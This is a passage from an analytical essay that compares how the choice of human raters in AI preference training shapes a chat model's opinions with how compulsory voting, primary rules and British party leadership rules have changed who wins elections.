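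In six of the seven families, the chat version moved in the direction one might expect from the developer's home country. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China.

The paper's title attributes the result to humans, but the study did not examine any raters. It found a change between the base model and the chat model, and the training between those stages can include example replies, safety training and ratings from people or other models. The base models may also have had preferences that the test did not bring out. A developer's nationality does not establish where its raters live, either. InstructGPT's developer, OpenAI, is American, but its raters included Filipinos and Bangladeshis.

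A company's written rules could produce the same shift. Bladon and Bent write that they can't tell from their own data whether the shift was deliberate or a side effect, and that developers disclose too little to separate the effects of different parts of later training. The experiment with Anthropic's constitution and the public's partly tests whether written rules have this effect. Changing the principles did not shift the model towards either political side, though other rules might.

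### Why the raters can't be read off the answers

In the earlier formula, the ideal result of training depends on the raters, the starting model and the penalty β. Many combinations of these lead to the same result, so an audit, which measures only the result, can't show which combination produced it.

| Starting model gives X | Raters choose X | β | Finished model gives X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.1 | 88% |
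| 50% | 73% | 0.5 | 88% |
| 88% | 50% | any | 88% |
| 97.4% | 46% | 0.1 | 88% |

In the last row, most raters preferred Y, but the starting model favoured X so strongly that the finished model still does. Someone who saw only the 88% would probably guess that most raters preferred X.

Testing the base model as well fills in the first column but still leaves the raters and β unknown. Real training also includes example replies and written rules, which the formula leaves out. Example replies can have a large effect, as Ryan and colleagues found when they tested how well models understood conversations in different kinds of English. The base models were about equally accurate for American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. Training Mistral on example replies raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians, while later training on preferences changed accuracy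 much less.

The reward model also reproduces its raters' choices imperfectly. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a reward model trained on data that included Anthropic's 160,800 preference pairs. On 26% of those pairs, the model gave the higher score to the reply that raters had rejected. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both before and after this training. Some of the raters' choices on those pairs may have been mistakes or close calls, but an audit of the reward model would miss them whatever the reason for the disagreement.

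Even a perfect record of the raters' choices would not reveal their demographics. For example, conservative raters who prefer clear, polite replies could train a model that sounds liberal if the clearer reply in each pair also happened to lean left.

### The record a developer would have to publish

Ryan and colleagues point out that OpenAI described InstructGPT's raters, but most datasets of human preferences since then haven't described theirs. PRISM and Community Alignment, both released later, do describe their raters, but they are research datasets, not records of how a company trained a commercial model. To trace a model's opinions to its raters, outsiders would also need information about the other possible causes of those opinions.

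| Possible cause | What the developer would have to publish |
|---|---|
| The kind of people who rated | Raters' country, language, age, education and politics, and how the developer recruited them |
| Screening | How many people the developer rejected or removed, and why |
| A few prolific raters | The number of ratings from each person |
| Instructions | The exact wording that raters saw |
| The choice of replies | Both replies in every pair, and which model wrote them |
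| Ratings from AI | A label on every rating that came from a model |
| The base model and other training | Copies of the model from before and after each stage, with the data and written rules used in each |

To trace a model's opinions to its raters, researchers would need each rater's choices under an anonymous code, not just a summary of the raters' demographics. They could then change the mix of raters, retrain the model from the same starting point and see whether its opinions changed. Experiments that vary the mix of raters work this way, but they use small open models.

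Publishing raters' ages, countries, education and politics could reveal who they are. A developer could instead give outside researchers controlled access to the data, or run its own test of how raters affect the model's opinions. For the test, it would train copies of the model on feedback from different groups of raters and from random halves of the whole pool, ask each copy the same opinion questions, and publish the differences in their answers.

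## How turnout laws and primary rules change who wins elections

Elections provide a much longer record than AI feedback of what happens when different people take part in a choice. Governments have made voting compulsory, given the vote to people who lacked it, and let people outside a party help choose its candidates. Some of these reforms raised turnout sharply without visibly changing the results, while others led to large changes in policy.

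### Estimating what a law did

Researchers can better estimate the effect of a new election law when some states adopt it and others don't. Comparing only the elections before and after the law could mix its effect with that of a recession or a popular leader in the same years. Suppose turnout rises from 70% to 90% in a state that makes voting compulsory, and from 72% to 75% in a neighbouring state that does not. Assuming turnout in the first state would also have risen 3 points without the law, the law's estimated effect is 20 − 3 = 17 points. This method is called difference-in-differences.

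If states adopt the law in different years, researchers can repeat the comparison for each adoption, which makes a single coincidence less likely to explain the whole result. The method still assumes that the states would have moved in parallel without the law. Researchers can check whether they moved in parallel before it, but not whether they would have continued to. If something else happens in the adopting states just as the law takes effect, the estimate includes its effect too. Comparing late adopters with early ones can also mislead if the law's effect builds up slowly, because the early adopters are still changing.

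### Compulsory voting in Australia

Australia's states made voting compulsory at different times in the early twentieth century. Fowler (2013), in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, found that wealthy Australians had voted far more than working-class Australians before the change. He estimated that compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of votes and seats by 7 to 10 points. Comparing Australia with other developed countries, he also found that compulsory voting increased its spending on pensions.

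A gain this large requires new voters to be much more likely than existing voters to support Labor. If existing voters don't change their minds, the gain equals new voters' share of the electorate times the difference in support between the two groups. If turnout rose from 66% to 90%, new voters would make up 24/90, or 27%, of the electorate. To raise Labor's share by 7 to 10 points, their support for Labor would have to be 26 to 38 points higher than existing voters'. If existing voters gave Labor 45%, new voters would have to give it between 71% and 83%. Strong class loyalties could produce such a gap, but it is large enough that other explanations are worth checking.

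In *Compulsory voting, turnout, and support for left-wing parties*, Held (2023) reanalysed the Australian case using 4,219 records from individual electoral districts. He found little evidence that higher turnout directly raised Labor's share of the vote. But Labor stood in more districts once voting was compulsory, and this can raise a party's overall share without changing anyone's opinion. For example, suppose a party stands in 80 of 100 equal districts and wins 50% of the vote in each. Its overall share is 40%. If it then stands in the other 20 and wins 35% in each, its overall share rises to 47%.

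Labor's gain may still be an effect of the law, since the party might not have contested those districts otherwise. In that case, the law helped Labor, as Fowler claims, but for a different reason. Held also notes that a change in the electoral system and the Great Depression could have distorted the original estimate. If either helped Labor in the adopting states around the time the law took effect, the estimate would wrongly count that gain as an effect of the law.

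Researchers also disagree about whether compulsory voting helps small parties. In an earlier conference paper, *The Electoral Consequences of Compulsory Voting*, Held argued that it mainly strengthens the large parties on both sides at the expense of independents and minor parties. *Compulsory Voting, Party Stability* concludes that Australia's system favours left-wing and minor parties. Using a survey from the 1996 federal election, it estimates that compulsory voting took about 5 per cent of first-preference votes away from the conservative Liberal-National coalition. That estimate depends on predicting who would have stayed at home under a voluntary system, which nobody could observe.

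### Compulsory voting in Austria

Austria has more changes to compare, because its nine states introduced and repealed compulsory voting at different times and for different kinds of election. Until 1980, every state required people to vote in presidential elections. A constitutional amendment in 1982 let the states decide, and five dropped the requirement. In 1992, the national parliament ended compulsory voting in parliamentary elections everywhere, and the states gradually repealed the laws that remained. The authorities almost never fined anyone for not voting, and the law accepted a wide range of excuses.

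Hoffman, León and Lombardi (2015), in *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending*, studied Austrian elections from 1949 to 2010 and found that compulsory voting raised turnout from roughly 80% to 90%, even though enforcement was weak. *Compulsory Voting, Voter Turnout and Asymmetrical Habit-formation* made a narrower comparison, of towns on either side of a border between two states, and found an increase of only 3.4 percentage points, so the effect may have been smaller in some places.

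The extra turnout had no detectable effect on the results. The vote shares of the left and the right, the number of parties and the winner's margin all stayed about the same. State governments did not clearly change how much they spent or what they spent it on. Estimates of the change in total spending ranged from a 0.9% decrease to a 7.1% increase.

The 1992 repeal is especially useful because the national parliament imposed it on the states that still had compulsory voting. Local politicians could not have timed the change to suit trends in their own state, and turnout in these states had moved in parallel with turnout in the others beforehand. Hoffman and colleagues describe a separate study by Ferwerda, which used municipal results and found only a slight rise in the Social Democrats' vote and a slight fall in the vote for minor parties.

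Hoffman and colleagues used surveys from 1986 and 2003 to explain why the results hardly changed. Compulsory voting raised turnout by nearly 15 percentage points among people with no party preference, but by only 3 or 4 among supporters of the main parties. The effect also seemed larger among people who had little interest in politics or did not read a newspaper regularly. If these people split their votes much as everyone else did, adding them would leave each party's share about the same.

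The surveys also suggest that the law had a larger effect on women and on people with below-average incomes. So the law may have changed the electorate's mix of sexes and incomes without changing its politics. This evidence is weaker, since it compares only nine states at two points in time. The researchers also could not check directly how the new voters had voted. About 17% of people did not say which party they had chosen, and refusal rates varied with political views.

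Between 15% and 30% of the people the law brought to the polls cast invalid ballots, so new voters supplied less than a tenth of the valid votes. If their support for the left had been 10 points higher than other voters', the left's share would have risen by less than one point. A study of nine states could easily miss a change that small, so the Austrian result does not prove that new voters had exactly the same preferences as other voters.

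### New voters with a shared demand

Compulsory voting had a much larger effect on referendums in Switzerland. In *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?*, Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid (2016) found that a law backed by penalties increased support for left-wing positions by up to 20 percentage points. They argue that the law led people with the lowest incomes to vote, and that these people wanted different policies.

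The form of the vote may also have mattered. A person with no loyalty to any party can still vote for a policy that would benefit them in a referendum, but in an Austrian election they would first have to connect the policy with a party. Low income alone can't explain the Swiss result, since Austria's law also seems to have had its largest effect on people with lower incomes.

Giving the vote to a group that had been shut out can also change policy a great deal. Miller (2008) estimated that extending the vote to women in the United States raised government spending on health by about a third. Fujiwara (2015) estimated a similar increase from the introduction of electronic voting in Brazil, which in effect gave the vote to people who could not read. Hoffman and colleagues contrast these estimates with their Austrian results, in which the highest plausible increase in total spending was 7%.

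Miller and Fujiwara estimate effects on what governments did, not on who won. A politician who expects women to vote can promise more health spending and keep the same seat, so new voters can change policy without changing who wins. This works only if those voters want something that politicians can recognise and offer. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that parties had little reason to court Austria's new voters if those voters paid little attention to policy.

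Higher turnout does not always lead to more spending on poorer people. When Swiss cantons introduced postal voting, turnout rose and the average voter became less educated and less informed about politics, but welfare spending fell by 4 to 7%, according to a study by Hodler and others that Hoffman and colleagues discuss. Hodler and others attribute the fall to campaign advertising, which lobby groups pay for and which sways less informed voters more easily. If so, knowing what new voters would gain from a policy isn't enough to predict how they will vote.

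### Opening party primaries in the United States

In the United States, most candidates must win a primary, an election to choose a party's nominee, before they run in the general election. Some states hold closed primaries, in which only people registered with the party can vote. Others also admit independents or let anyone vote. Reformers have long hoped that admitting more people would produce more moderate winners, because the most committed party members tend to hold the strongest views.

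McGhee, Masket and colleagues (2014), in *A Primary Cause of Partisanship?*, tested this with data on state legislators from 1992 to 2010, a period when state parties changed their primary rules 22 times. The researchers placed legislators on a liberal-to-conservative scale by how they voted in the legislature, and examined newly elected members because politicians rarely change their positions once in office.

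Opening the primaries made little difference. The largest moderating effect was 0.22 on this scale, for Democrats in states where anyone could choose either party's primary in private, compared with a gap of 0.96 between the average Democrat and the average Republican in a typical state. In states that admitted independents but not members of the other party, the winners in both parties were slightly more extreme than under closed rules. None of these effects held in every version of the analysis.

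States might open their primaries because their politics are already becoming more extreme, which would hide a moderating effect. McGhee and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a 2000 Supreme Court decision that forced Alaska, California and Washington to abandon the blanket primary, in which any voter could choose any party's candidate for each office. All three adopted more restrictive rules. Only California's Democrats then became more extreme, the change the reformers' theory predicts. In the other two states, new Democratic legislators were slightly more moderate than before, and there was no clear effect on Republicans in any of the three.

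Hill (2015), in *Institution of Nomination and the Policy Ideology of Primary Electorates*, pointed out that such studies assume closed rules produce more extreme primary voters. He tested this with two surveys, from 2010 and 2012, of about 55,000 Americans each. Respondents gave their opinions on a range of policies, and Hill combined each person's answers to 17 questions into a single score from liberal to conservative. Official records showed who had voted in a primary.

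Primary voters' scores were about as spread out in states with closed or nearly closed primaries as in other states. In 2010, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.08 in the closed or nearly closed states and 1.07 in the others. In 2012, it was 1.15 and 1.17. If closed primaries attracted more extreme voters, the spread would be wider in those states, because Democrats would be further to the left and Republicans further to the right. California moved from closed to open primaries between the two elections, and Hill found little sign that its primary voters became more moderate.

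Yet Hill's main estimates also showed that primary voters were more extreme than general-election voters in every district of the House of Representatives. In almost every district, they were also more extreme than the people who voted for the same party in the general election. Primary voters may therefore pull candidates away from the centre, as the reformers argue, but changing the rules may not bring in a different kind of voter. People who care enough to vote in a primary may do so under any rules, while most moderates stay at home even when they are allowed to vote.

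Another possible reason, according to McGhee and colleagues, is that voters can only choose among the candidates they hear about. Donors and party activists, who supply a campaign's money and volunteers, may hold stronger views than the average party member. If they refuse to support moderates, moderate voters will have no moderate candidate to choose even when the primary is open to them.

### One ballot for all candidates

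A more radical reform, the top-two primary, replaces separate party contests with a single ballot listing all candidates. Every voter can choose any of them, and the two with the most votes advance to the general election, even if they belong to the same party. Washington first used the current version in 2008 and California in 2012.

In *Reducing Legislative Polarization*, Grose (2020) measured how extreme the voting records of members of the House of Representatives were from 2003 to 2018, on a scale from 0 to 1. Members from states with top-two primaries were 0.07 to 0.10 more moderate than those from states with more closed primaries, after he adjusted for differences between states, years and districts. Among newly elected members, the difference was up to 0.185.

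Grose's explanation focuses on districts that one party dominates. Under the usual rules, the dominant party's primary decides the winner. In a top-two system, two Democrats can face each other in the general election. Voters then can't use party labels to choose between them, and Republicans can vote for the more moderate one. Even a politician who has never faced such a contest may become more moderate to prepare for one.

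*Has the Top Two Primary Elected More Moderates?* (2017), a study of state legislators in California and Washington, gives the example of a 2012 race for the California State Assembly. In a heavily Democratic district, Michael Allen, a sitting legislator from the party's union wing, came first in the primary with 31%. Marc Levine, a more moderate Democrat, won 24%, and a Republican won 21%. Under the old rules, Allen would have faced the Republican and would almost certainly have won. Under the top-two rules, he faced Levine instead and lost 51% to 49%.

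This also helps reconcile Grose's result with Hill's. California's primary electorate hardly changed, but in districts like this one, the choice between two Democrats passed from primary voters to general-election voters, whom Hill had found to be more moderate everywhere. The top-two system can therefore change who decides a contest without bringing any new voters to the polls.

The size of the effect is still in doubt. Grose had about 3,500 records, but only three states moved into or out of the top-two system. When California adopted it in 2012, the state also began using new district boundaries drawn by an independent commission and let legislators serve longer. The 2017 study found a modest and inconsistent effect overall. California's Democrats moderated somewhat, partly because of the new boundaries, and there was less evidence of moderation in Washington. Grose reports similar results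 when he accounts for redistricting commissions.

His evidence on ordinary open primaries is weaker. He found that they were associated with winners about 0.04 to 0.05 more moderate. In one of his two main models, the estimate was 0.047 with a standard error of 0.025, which is statistically significant at the usual level only if one assumes in advance that open primaries can't produce more extreme winners. McGhee and colleagues had found some signs that they can.

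Alaska went further in 2022, when it began sending the four leading candidates from a single primary to a general election with ranked-choice voting. Voters rank the candidates, and if nobody has a majority, the last-placed candidate drops out and those votes pass to the voters' next choices. Donovan, Tolbert and Micatka (2025), in *Composition of the Electorate in Alaska’s Top-four Nonpartisan Primary*, found that primary turnout increased most among independents, liberals and younger people. Here, unlike in Hill's data, a new primary rule seems to have changed who voted, though the researchers caution that they had only a short period to study.

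*Assessing Alaska's top-4 primary and ranked choice voting electoral reform* (Wright, Reilly and Lublin, 2025) compares elections before and after the reform, including rematches between the same candidates. After the reform, more extremists ran, but the winners were more likely to be centrists who would work with the other party. The best-known example is Lisa Murkowski, a moderate Republican senator who kept her seat in 2022. *Electoral Innovation and the Alaska System* (Sinclair, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) treats her case as a test of whether such rules protect moderates from defeat in a party primary.

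Vanderklipp (2026), writing for Sightline, which favours the reform, reported that the effects lasted through the 2024 elections. But Alaska is one state, and it introduced the new primary and ranked-choice voting together. A comparison over time can't show which change helped the centrists, or whether they would have done well anyway. Few other states have tried anything similar, so comparing states can't yet settle the question. In September 2025, Ballotpedia's *Top two primary* listed only California, Washington and Nebraska as using a top-two system for some elections.

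### From new voters to a new winner

For added voters to change the winner, a rule must bring in people who would not otherwise have voted, they must want something different from existing voters, and the contest must be close enough for them to decide it. Opening American primaries usually seems to fail the first condition, because much the same kinds of people vote under either rule. Austria's law did bring in new voters, but they apparently had no strong preference for either side.

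The table uses the earlier formula to show how much the number of new voters and the difference in their preferences matter. It assumes that everyone who voted before still votes the same way.

| Turnout before and after | New voters' share of the electorate | Extra support for a party among new voters | Gain in the party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | 11% | 5 points | 0.6 points |
| 80% to 90% | 11% | 30 points | 3.3 points |
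| 66% to 90% | 27% | 5 points | 1.3 points |
| 66% to 90% | 27% | 30 points | 8.0 points |

In a two-way race, a party that would otherwise get 48% of the vote wins with a gain of 3.3 points but still loses with a gain of 1.3. A party that would otherwise get 40% loses in every row. In most national elections, the people who care most already vote, so a new rule can add only a limited number of distinctive voters. This limit may not apply to party leadership votes.

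A legislative election decides many seats at once, so a small gain in a party's vote share can change the result in the closest seats even if it wouldn't change a typical one. If a party gains one percentage point everywhere, it picks up only the two-way seats where it would otherwise have had between 49% and 50% of the vote. The effect on the legislature depends on how many seats are that close and whether the new voters live in them.

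The calculation also holds the candidates fixed, but several of these reforms changed who ran. Labor contested more districts in Australia, and more extremists ran in Alaska. In California, Levine ran even though his party's leaders had discouraged him, and the new rules allowed a second round between him and Allen, which the old rules would not have.

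## How party rules change who wins leadership contests

A party can change who chooses its leader much more abruptly than a turnout law changes a national electorate. Labour, Britain's main centre-left party, has rewritten its leadership election rules several times since 1980. Separate counts survive for each group that voted in 2010 and 2015, so both contests can be recounted under different rules.

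### A third of the vote each

In its 2010 leadership election, Labour gave a third of the vote to its members of the UK and European parliaments (MPs and MEPs), a third to ordinary party members, and a third to members of trade unions and other affiliated organisations. Voters ranked the candidates, and the final round was between two brothers, David and Ed Miliband. The count is in *Leadership elections* (Johnston, 2026), a briefing for the UK parliament.

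| Group | Votes | David Miliband | Ed Miliband |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPs and MEPs | 262 | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| Party members | 122,806 | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| Trade unionists and other affiliates | 199,671 | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Total, with each group worth a third | | 49.3% | 50.7% |

David led in two of the three groups, by 7 and 9 points, but lost because Ed led by 20 points among trade unionists. David would have won under slightly different weights, such as 28% for trade unionists and 36% for each of the other groups. He would also have won if six MPs had switched to him, since one MP's vote counted as much as those of about 470 party members.

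If every ballot had counted equally, either candidate could have won, depending on how many trade unionists took part. They cast 62% of the ballots in the final round, so Ed's total would have risen to 54%. Turnout among affiliates was only 9% (Quinn 2023, *Parliamentarians versus party members?*), and some unions sent out their leaders' endorsement of Ed with the ballot papers. If trade unionists had cast 17% of the ballots, as they did in 2015, and members had cast the rest, David would have won with 52%.

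### Equal votes and a £3 fee

After complaints about union influence, Labour replaced the three sections in 2014 with a single ballot in which every vote counted the same. Trade unionists now had to sign up individually, as "affiliated supporters". Members of the public could become "registered supporters" by declaring that they shared Labour's values and paying a fee (£3 in 2015).

Labour first used these rules after losing the 2015 general election. Three of the candidates, Andy Burnham, Yvette Cooper and Liz Kendall, came from the party's mainstream. The fourth, Jeremy Corbyn, was a left-wing MP who had voted against his own party 428 times while it was in government. People who joined during the first three months of the contest could vote, and full membership rose from 200,000 in May to 294,000 in August. Quinn breaks down the result in *The British Labour Party's Leadership Election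 of 2015*.

| Group | Votes | Share of all votes | Support for Corbyn | Points added to his total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full members | 245,520 | 58% | 49.6% | 28.8 |
| Affiliated supporters | 71,546 | 17% | 57.6% | 9.8 |
| Registered supporters | 105,598 | 25% | 83.8% | 20.9 |
| Total | 422,664 | 100% | | 59.5 |

Each figure in the last column is the group's share of all votes multiplied by its support for Corbyn. Registered supporters cast more than a third of his votes, but he would have won in the first round without them, with 51.4% of the combined vote of full members and affiliated supporters. Among full members alone he won just under half the vote, but Quinn estimates from a poll that he would have beaten Burnham among them by 56% to 44% in a final round.

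Trade unionists had much less influence than critics of the new rules predicted. Wickham-Jones (2015) calculates in *Trade union members did not shape the Labour leadership result* that they received about 27% of the ballot papers but cast less than 17% of the votes, because fewer than half of them voted. Turnout was 93% among registered supporters, who had paid to take part.

### Corbyn's chances under the older rules

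Until 1981, Labour's MPs alone chose the leader. Corbyn would almost certainly have lost such a vote. Only 36 of the 232 MPs nominated him, and up to 14 of those did so to broaden the debate rather than to make him leader. Burnham had 68 nominations and Cooper had 59, so Quinn concludes that one of them would have won.

The three-part system that Labour used in 2010 is harder to reconstruct. To win, a candidate's percentages in the three groups had to add up to more than 150, which is an average of 50% per group. Quinn assumes that members and trade unionists would have voted as they did in 2015. On first preferences, Corbyn would then have needed about 43% of MPs and MEPs. For later rounds, Quinn used a poll to estimate how supporters of the eliminated candidates would have divided. In a final round against Burnham, Corbyn would have had 56.3% of members and 61.9% of trade unionists, so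 the share of MPs and MEPs he needed was

150 − 56.3 − 61.9 = 31.8

or about 32%. Against Cooper he would have needed about 24%. Quinn thinks he would probably have fallen short, since he had struggled to get nominations from 15%.

A confidence vote among Labour's MPs in June 2016 supports this view. Only 40 of the 230, or 17%, backed Corbyn as leader. MPs had seen him lead the party by then, so he may have had more support in 2015, but he would have needed nearly twice the 2016 level to beat Burnham.

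The figure for trade unionists is the least certain in the calculation because it comes from people who chose to sign up, whereas the old system sent ballots to more than 2.5 million union members. If that wider group had split evenly between Corbyn and Burnham, Corbyn would have needed 44% of MPs and MEPs to win. Quinn also suggests that Corbyn's campaign might never have gained momentum if everyone had known that MPs would vote heavily against him.

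Abolishing the MPs' section therefore probably changed the winner, while the £3 vote mostly enlarged his majority.

### Members who changed their minds

Quinn nevertheless argues that the rules can't be the main explanation, because MPs could have used those same rules to keep Corbyn off the ballot. He also finds that Labour's voters had not moved far enough left to explain the result. In polls that asked them to place themselves on a scale from −100 (left) to +100 (right), their average position moved from −48 in 2010 to −57 in 2015, while the left-wing candidate's share of the leadership vote rose from 7%, for Diane Abbott, to 60%, for Corbyn.

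Voters in Labour's 2010 leadership contest were already left-wing. On average, they placed themselves nearer to Abbott than to either Miliband, yet she came last. Many members who considered themselves well to the left of David Miliband voted for him because they thought he could win a general election.

By 2015, far fewer members gave priority to winning the next election. Only 5% of Corbyn's supporters said they were backing him because he had the best chance of winning it, while 70% named his policies. Labour had just lost a second general election in a row, more heavily than expected, and none of the other candidates looked like an obvious winner. Members had less reason to compromise on policy if they doubted that anyone could win soon.

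The best way to separate this change of mind from the arrival of new voters is to look at long-standing members. Abbott was the first choice of 7% of members in 2010. In 2015, 44% of those who had joined before 2010 voted for Corbyn. That 37-point increase is about 70% of the 52-point rise in the left candidate's overall share. The comparison is rough, because some members had left the party in between and Corbyn may have been a stronger candidate than Abbott. The new arrivals may also have influenced long-standing members by making Corbyn look like a possible winner. His support among these members rose from 37% in July to 44% in September.

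Long-standing members might even have elected Corbyn on their own. If supporters of the eliminated candidates had split as Quinn estimates for all full members, Corbyn would have beaten Burnham among long-standing members with between 51% and 52% of the vote. That lead is well within a poll's margin of error, so newcomers may still have decided the result if only full members had voted.

### Who gets onto the ballot

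MPs could have prevented Corbyn's victory under the 2015 rules by refusing to nominate him. He needed nominations from 15% of them, or 35, and reached that number two minutes before the deadline. Without the lent nominations he might have had as few as 22, and members would have chosen among the other three candidates.

MPs had done the same for Abbott in 2010. She had 11 nominations the day before the deadline and finished with the 33 she needed, helped by her rival David Miliband. Quinn suggests that her poor result made MPs complacent about Corbyn. But in 2010, MPs still had a third of the vote and could use it to stop a candidate they had put on the ballot. By 2015, nomination was their only real power over the result.

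In 2016, Labour MPs tried to remove Corbyn, and 162 of the 231 nominated a challenger, Owen Smith. The party raised the supporters' fee to £25, allowed only two days to register, and barred members who had joined in the previous six months from voting. Corbyn still won with 62% of the vote and a majority in every group of voters, which is further evidence that he did not depend on supporters who had paid a low fee.

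He did depend on a ruling about nominations. Johnston describes how the party's rules were unclear about whether a sitting leader needed any, and its National Executive Committee decided by 18 votes to 14 that he needed none. Otherwise, he would have needed about 50 nominations from MPs and MEPs, and only 40 MPs had just supported him in the confidence vote.

Four years later, much the same system produced a more moderate leader. Keir Starmer won 56% of the vote in 2020, while Rebecca Long-Bailey, the left's candidate, won 28%. Registered supporters had been Corbyn's strongest group in 2015. This time there were fewer than 14,000 of them, each paying £25, and only 5% voted for Long-Bailey. Letting non-members vote favoured whichever candidate people were willing to pay to support, rather than the left in general.

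### The Conservatives in 2022

The Conservatives, Britain's main centre-right party, give their MPs a larger role. MPs vote in rounds until two candidates remain, and party members choose between them. In the summer of 2022, Rishi Sunak won 137 votes in the final round among MPs, Liz Truss 113 and Penny Mordaunt 105. Members then elected Truss with 57.4% of the vote. The Independent noted that this was the first time since 2001 that members had rejected the MPs' leading candidate.

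It is less clear that most MPs wanted Sunak. He led every round but finished with 39% of their votes. If MPs had then voted between just him and Truss, she would have needed 65 of Mordaunt's 105 supporters and he would have needed 41 to win. Quinn thinks Truss could plausibly have won such a vote, because many on the party's right considered Sunak disloyal and too willing to raise taxes. More MPs eventually endorsed her than him, though some may have done so because they expected her to win.

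Truss resigned after six weeks as prime minister. For the October contest to replace her, the party required each candidate to have nominations from 100 of its 357 MPs. Only Sunak submitted enough, so he became leader without a vote by the members, who had rejected him in the previous contest. The higher threshold was one cause of this result. Truss's failure had also changed the political situation, and her predecessor, Boris Johnson, had enough nominations to stand but chose not to.

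### How Andy Burnham became leader

In 2021, Labour abolished the registered supporter category, required six months' membership before a person could vote, and raised the share of its MPs who must nominate a candidate to 20%. Starmer had wanted to bring back separate voting sections for MPs, members and trade unionists, but dropped the idea when the unions objected. Quinn wrote in 2023 that the 20% threshold would make it easier for MPs to avoid a members' vote, particularly if a leader resigned while Labour was in government.

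That happened in 2026. Burnham, who had come second to Corbyn in 2015, was by then mayor of Greater Manchester, and only an MP can lead the party. According to PoliticsHome, he would need a vacant seat, the National Executive Committee's approval as a candidate, and a by-election win to return to parliament. He won Makerfield on 18 June, and Starmer announced four days later that he was resigning as leader.

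Labour then had 403 MPs, so each candidate needed 81 nominations. Burnham received 379, which left 24 MPs, too few for anyone else to qualify, as the Institute for Government's *How do Labour Party leadership contests work?* explains. He also needed nominations from affiliated organisations or local parties. Labour declared him leader on 17 July without a members' vote, and he became prime minister three days later. With a second candidate, members would have voted in August, under the timetable in the Labour Party's *Labour Leadership 2026* (2026). Only those who had joined by 25 December 2025 could have voted, so a surge of new members like the one in 2015 would have come too late.

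The 20% threshold could have left members with much less choice in earlier contests. In 2015, a candidate would have needed 47 nominations, and only Burnham and Cooper had that many. In 2020, only Starmer would have qualified, so members would have had no vote. Neither result is certain, because MPs might have spread their nominations differently under a higher threshold.

When two candidates pass the threshold, members can still overrule the MPs' preference. In the 2025 contest for deputy leader, which used the same rules, 175 MPs nominated Bridget Phillipson and 117 nominated Lucy Powell. Powell won the ballot of members and affiliated supporters with 54.3%, on a turnout of 16.6%.

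## What the election evidence implies for recruiting raters

A developer can assess a plan to recruit different raters by asking the same three questions as for a new voting rule: whether it brings in different people, whether those people want something different, and whether opinion is split closely enough for them to change the result.

### How far the conditions carry over

Survey researchers have reached the same first two conditions. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argue that a pool biases the ratings only if people's willingness to do the work correlates with the ratings they would give. In their example, a cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes is more likely to accept a job labelling photographs of possible parking violations, and also more likely to see a violation where others don't. If cyclists signed up more often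 but judged the photographs like everyone else, hiring too many of them would not bias the ratings.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) illustrate the third condition with a simulation in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They took 3,000 tweets that many people had judged as offensive or not, and invented a population of two equally large groups, one more tolerant than the real raters and the other stricter by the same amount. They then trained a small language model on either balanced ratings or ratings in which the tolerant group supplied two thirds or three quarters. Training on unbalanced ratings made the model worse at predicting what share of people would call a tweet offensive, but its yes-or-no classifications were about as accurate as with balanced ratings.

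Most of this happens because a skewed mix of raters changes a majority verdict only when the public is closely divided. Suppose one group is 20 points more likely than average to call a tweet offensive, the other is 20 points less likely, and the more tolerant group supplies three quarters of the ratings. The pooled rate is then 10 points below the public average, so the verdict changes only for tweets that between 50% and 60% of the public consider offensive.

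A developer can't identify the close pairs from knowing which models wrote the replies. In MultiPref, Jha found that experts' and crowdworkers' verdicts differed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models and 51% of pairs from models far apart in quality. With only two raters on each side, much of that disagreement is noise. A strong model and a weak one can also write equally good replies to a particular prompt. To find out whether a pair is close, a developer needs several people to judge it.

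### Replies as candidates

Labour's MPs lost their third of the vote in leadership elections in 2014, but they still decided who was on the ballot. Whoever generates the replies has a similar power over raters. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the simulated raters who wanted traditional replies but saw only replies that resembled each other were like voters choosing among candidates from one wing of a party.

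Developers have more of this power than MPs do, because they also choose the prompts, and therefore which contests take place. When they collect ratings in stages, one round also affects the candidates in the next. If the first pool of raters strongly preferred cautious replies, later pools might have had few blunt ones to choose from. So a developer whose model gives four similar replies on a topic should probably pay for more varied replies before paying for more varied raters.

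### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike voters, raters get instructions on how to judge. Coyne contrasts asking raters which reply best fits company policy with asking them to weigh helpfulness against harm as representatives of their community. The first question leaves little room for a rater's own values. Developers can also use test items and feedback to train raters to judge alike, so whom they hire matters less. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter warn that this training is expensive and hard to do at scale. It would also remove differences among raters that a developer may have recruited them for.

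Even the layout of the screen affects ratings. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, describes an experiment in which five designs of the same task produced rates of offensive language between 52% and 59%. That 7-point range is nearly as large as the 9-point shift between pools in the earlier two-group example. A developer who changes the raters and the instructions together can't tell which caused a change in the results.

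In an election, all voters also answer the same question, whereas often only one to three raters judge each pair of replies. If 60% of the public prefers reply X, a random panel of three will choose reply Y 35% of the time. Training averages out many such errors, but not those that come from a group's consistent preferences. Raters can also choose how much work to do and sometimes which tasks to take, so a pool that matches the public overall could still be mostly young men on the coding prompts.

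Raters don't campaign, except on open voting sites, where organised groups can. A contractor who never sees other people's ratings can't follow the majority, as some long-standing Labour members may have done in backing Corbyn. Most raters also have no party loyalty to guide their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum from genuine preferences to "non-attitudes", the answers people give when they have no opinion. Non-attitudes are probably less stable than votes and easier to shift by rewording the question.

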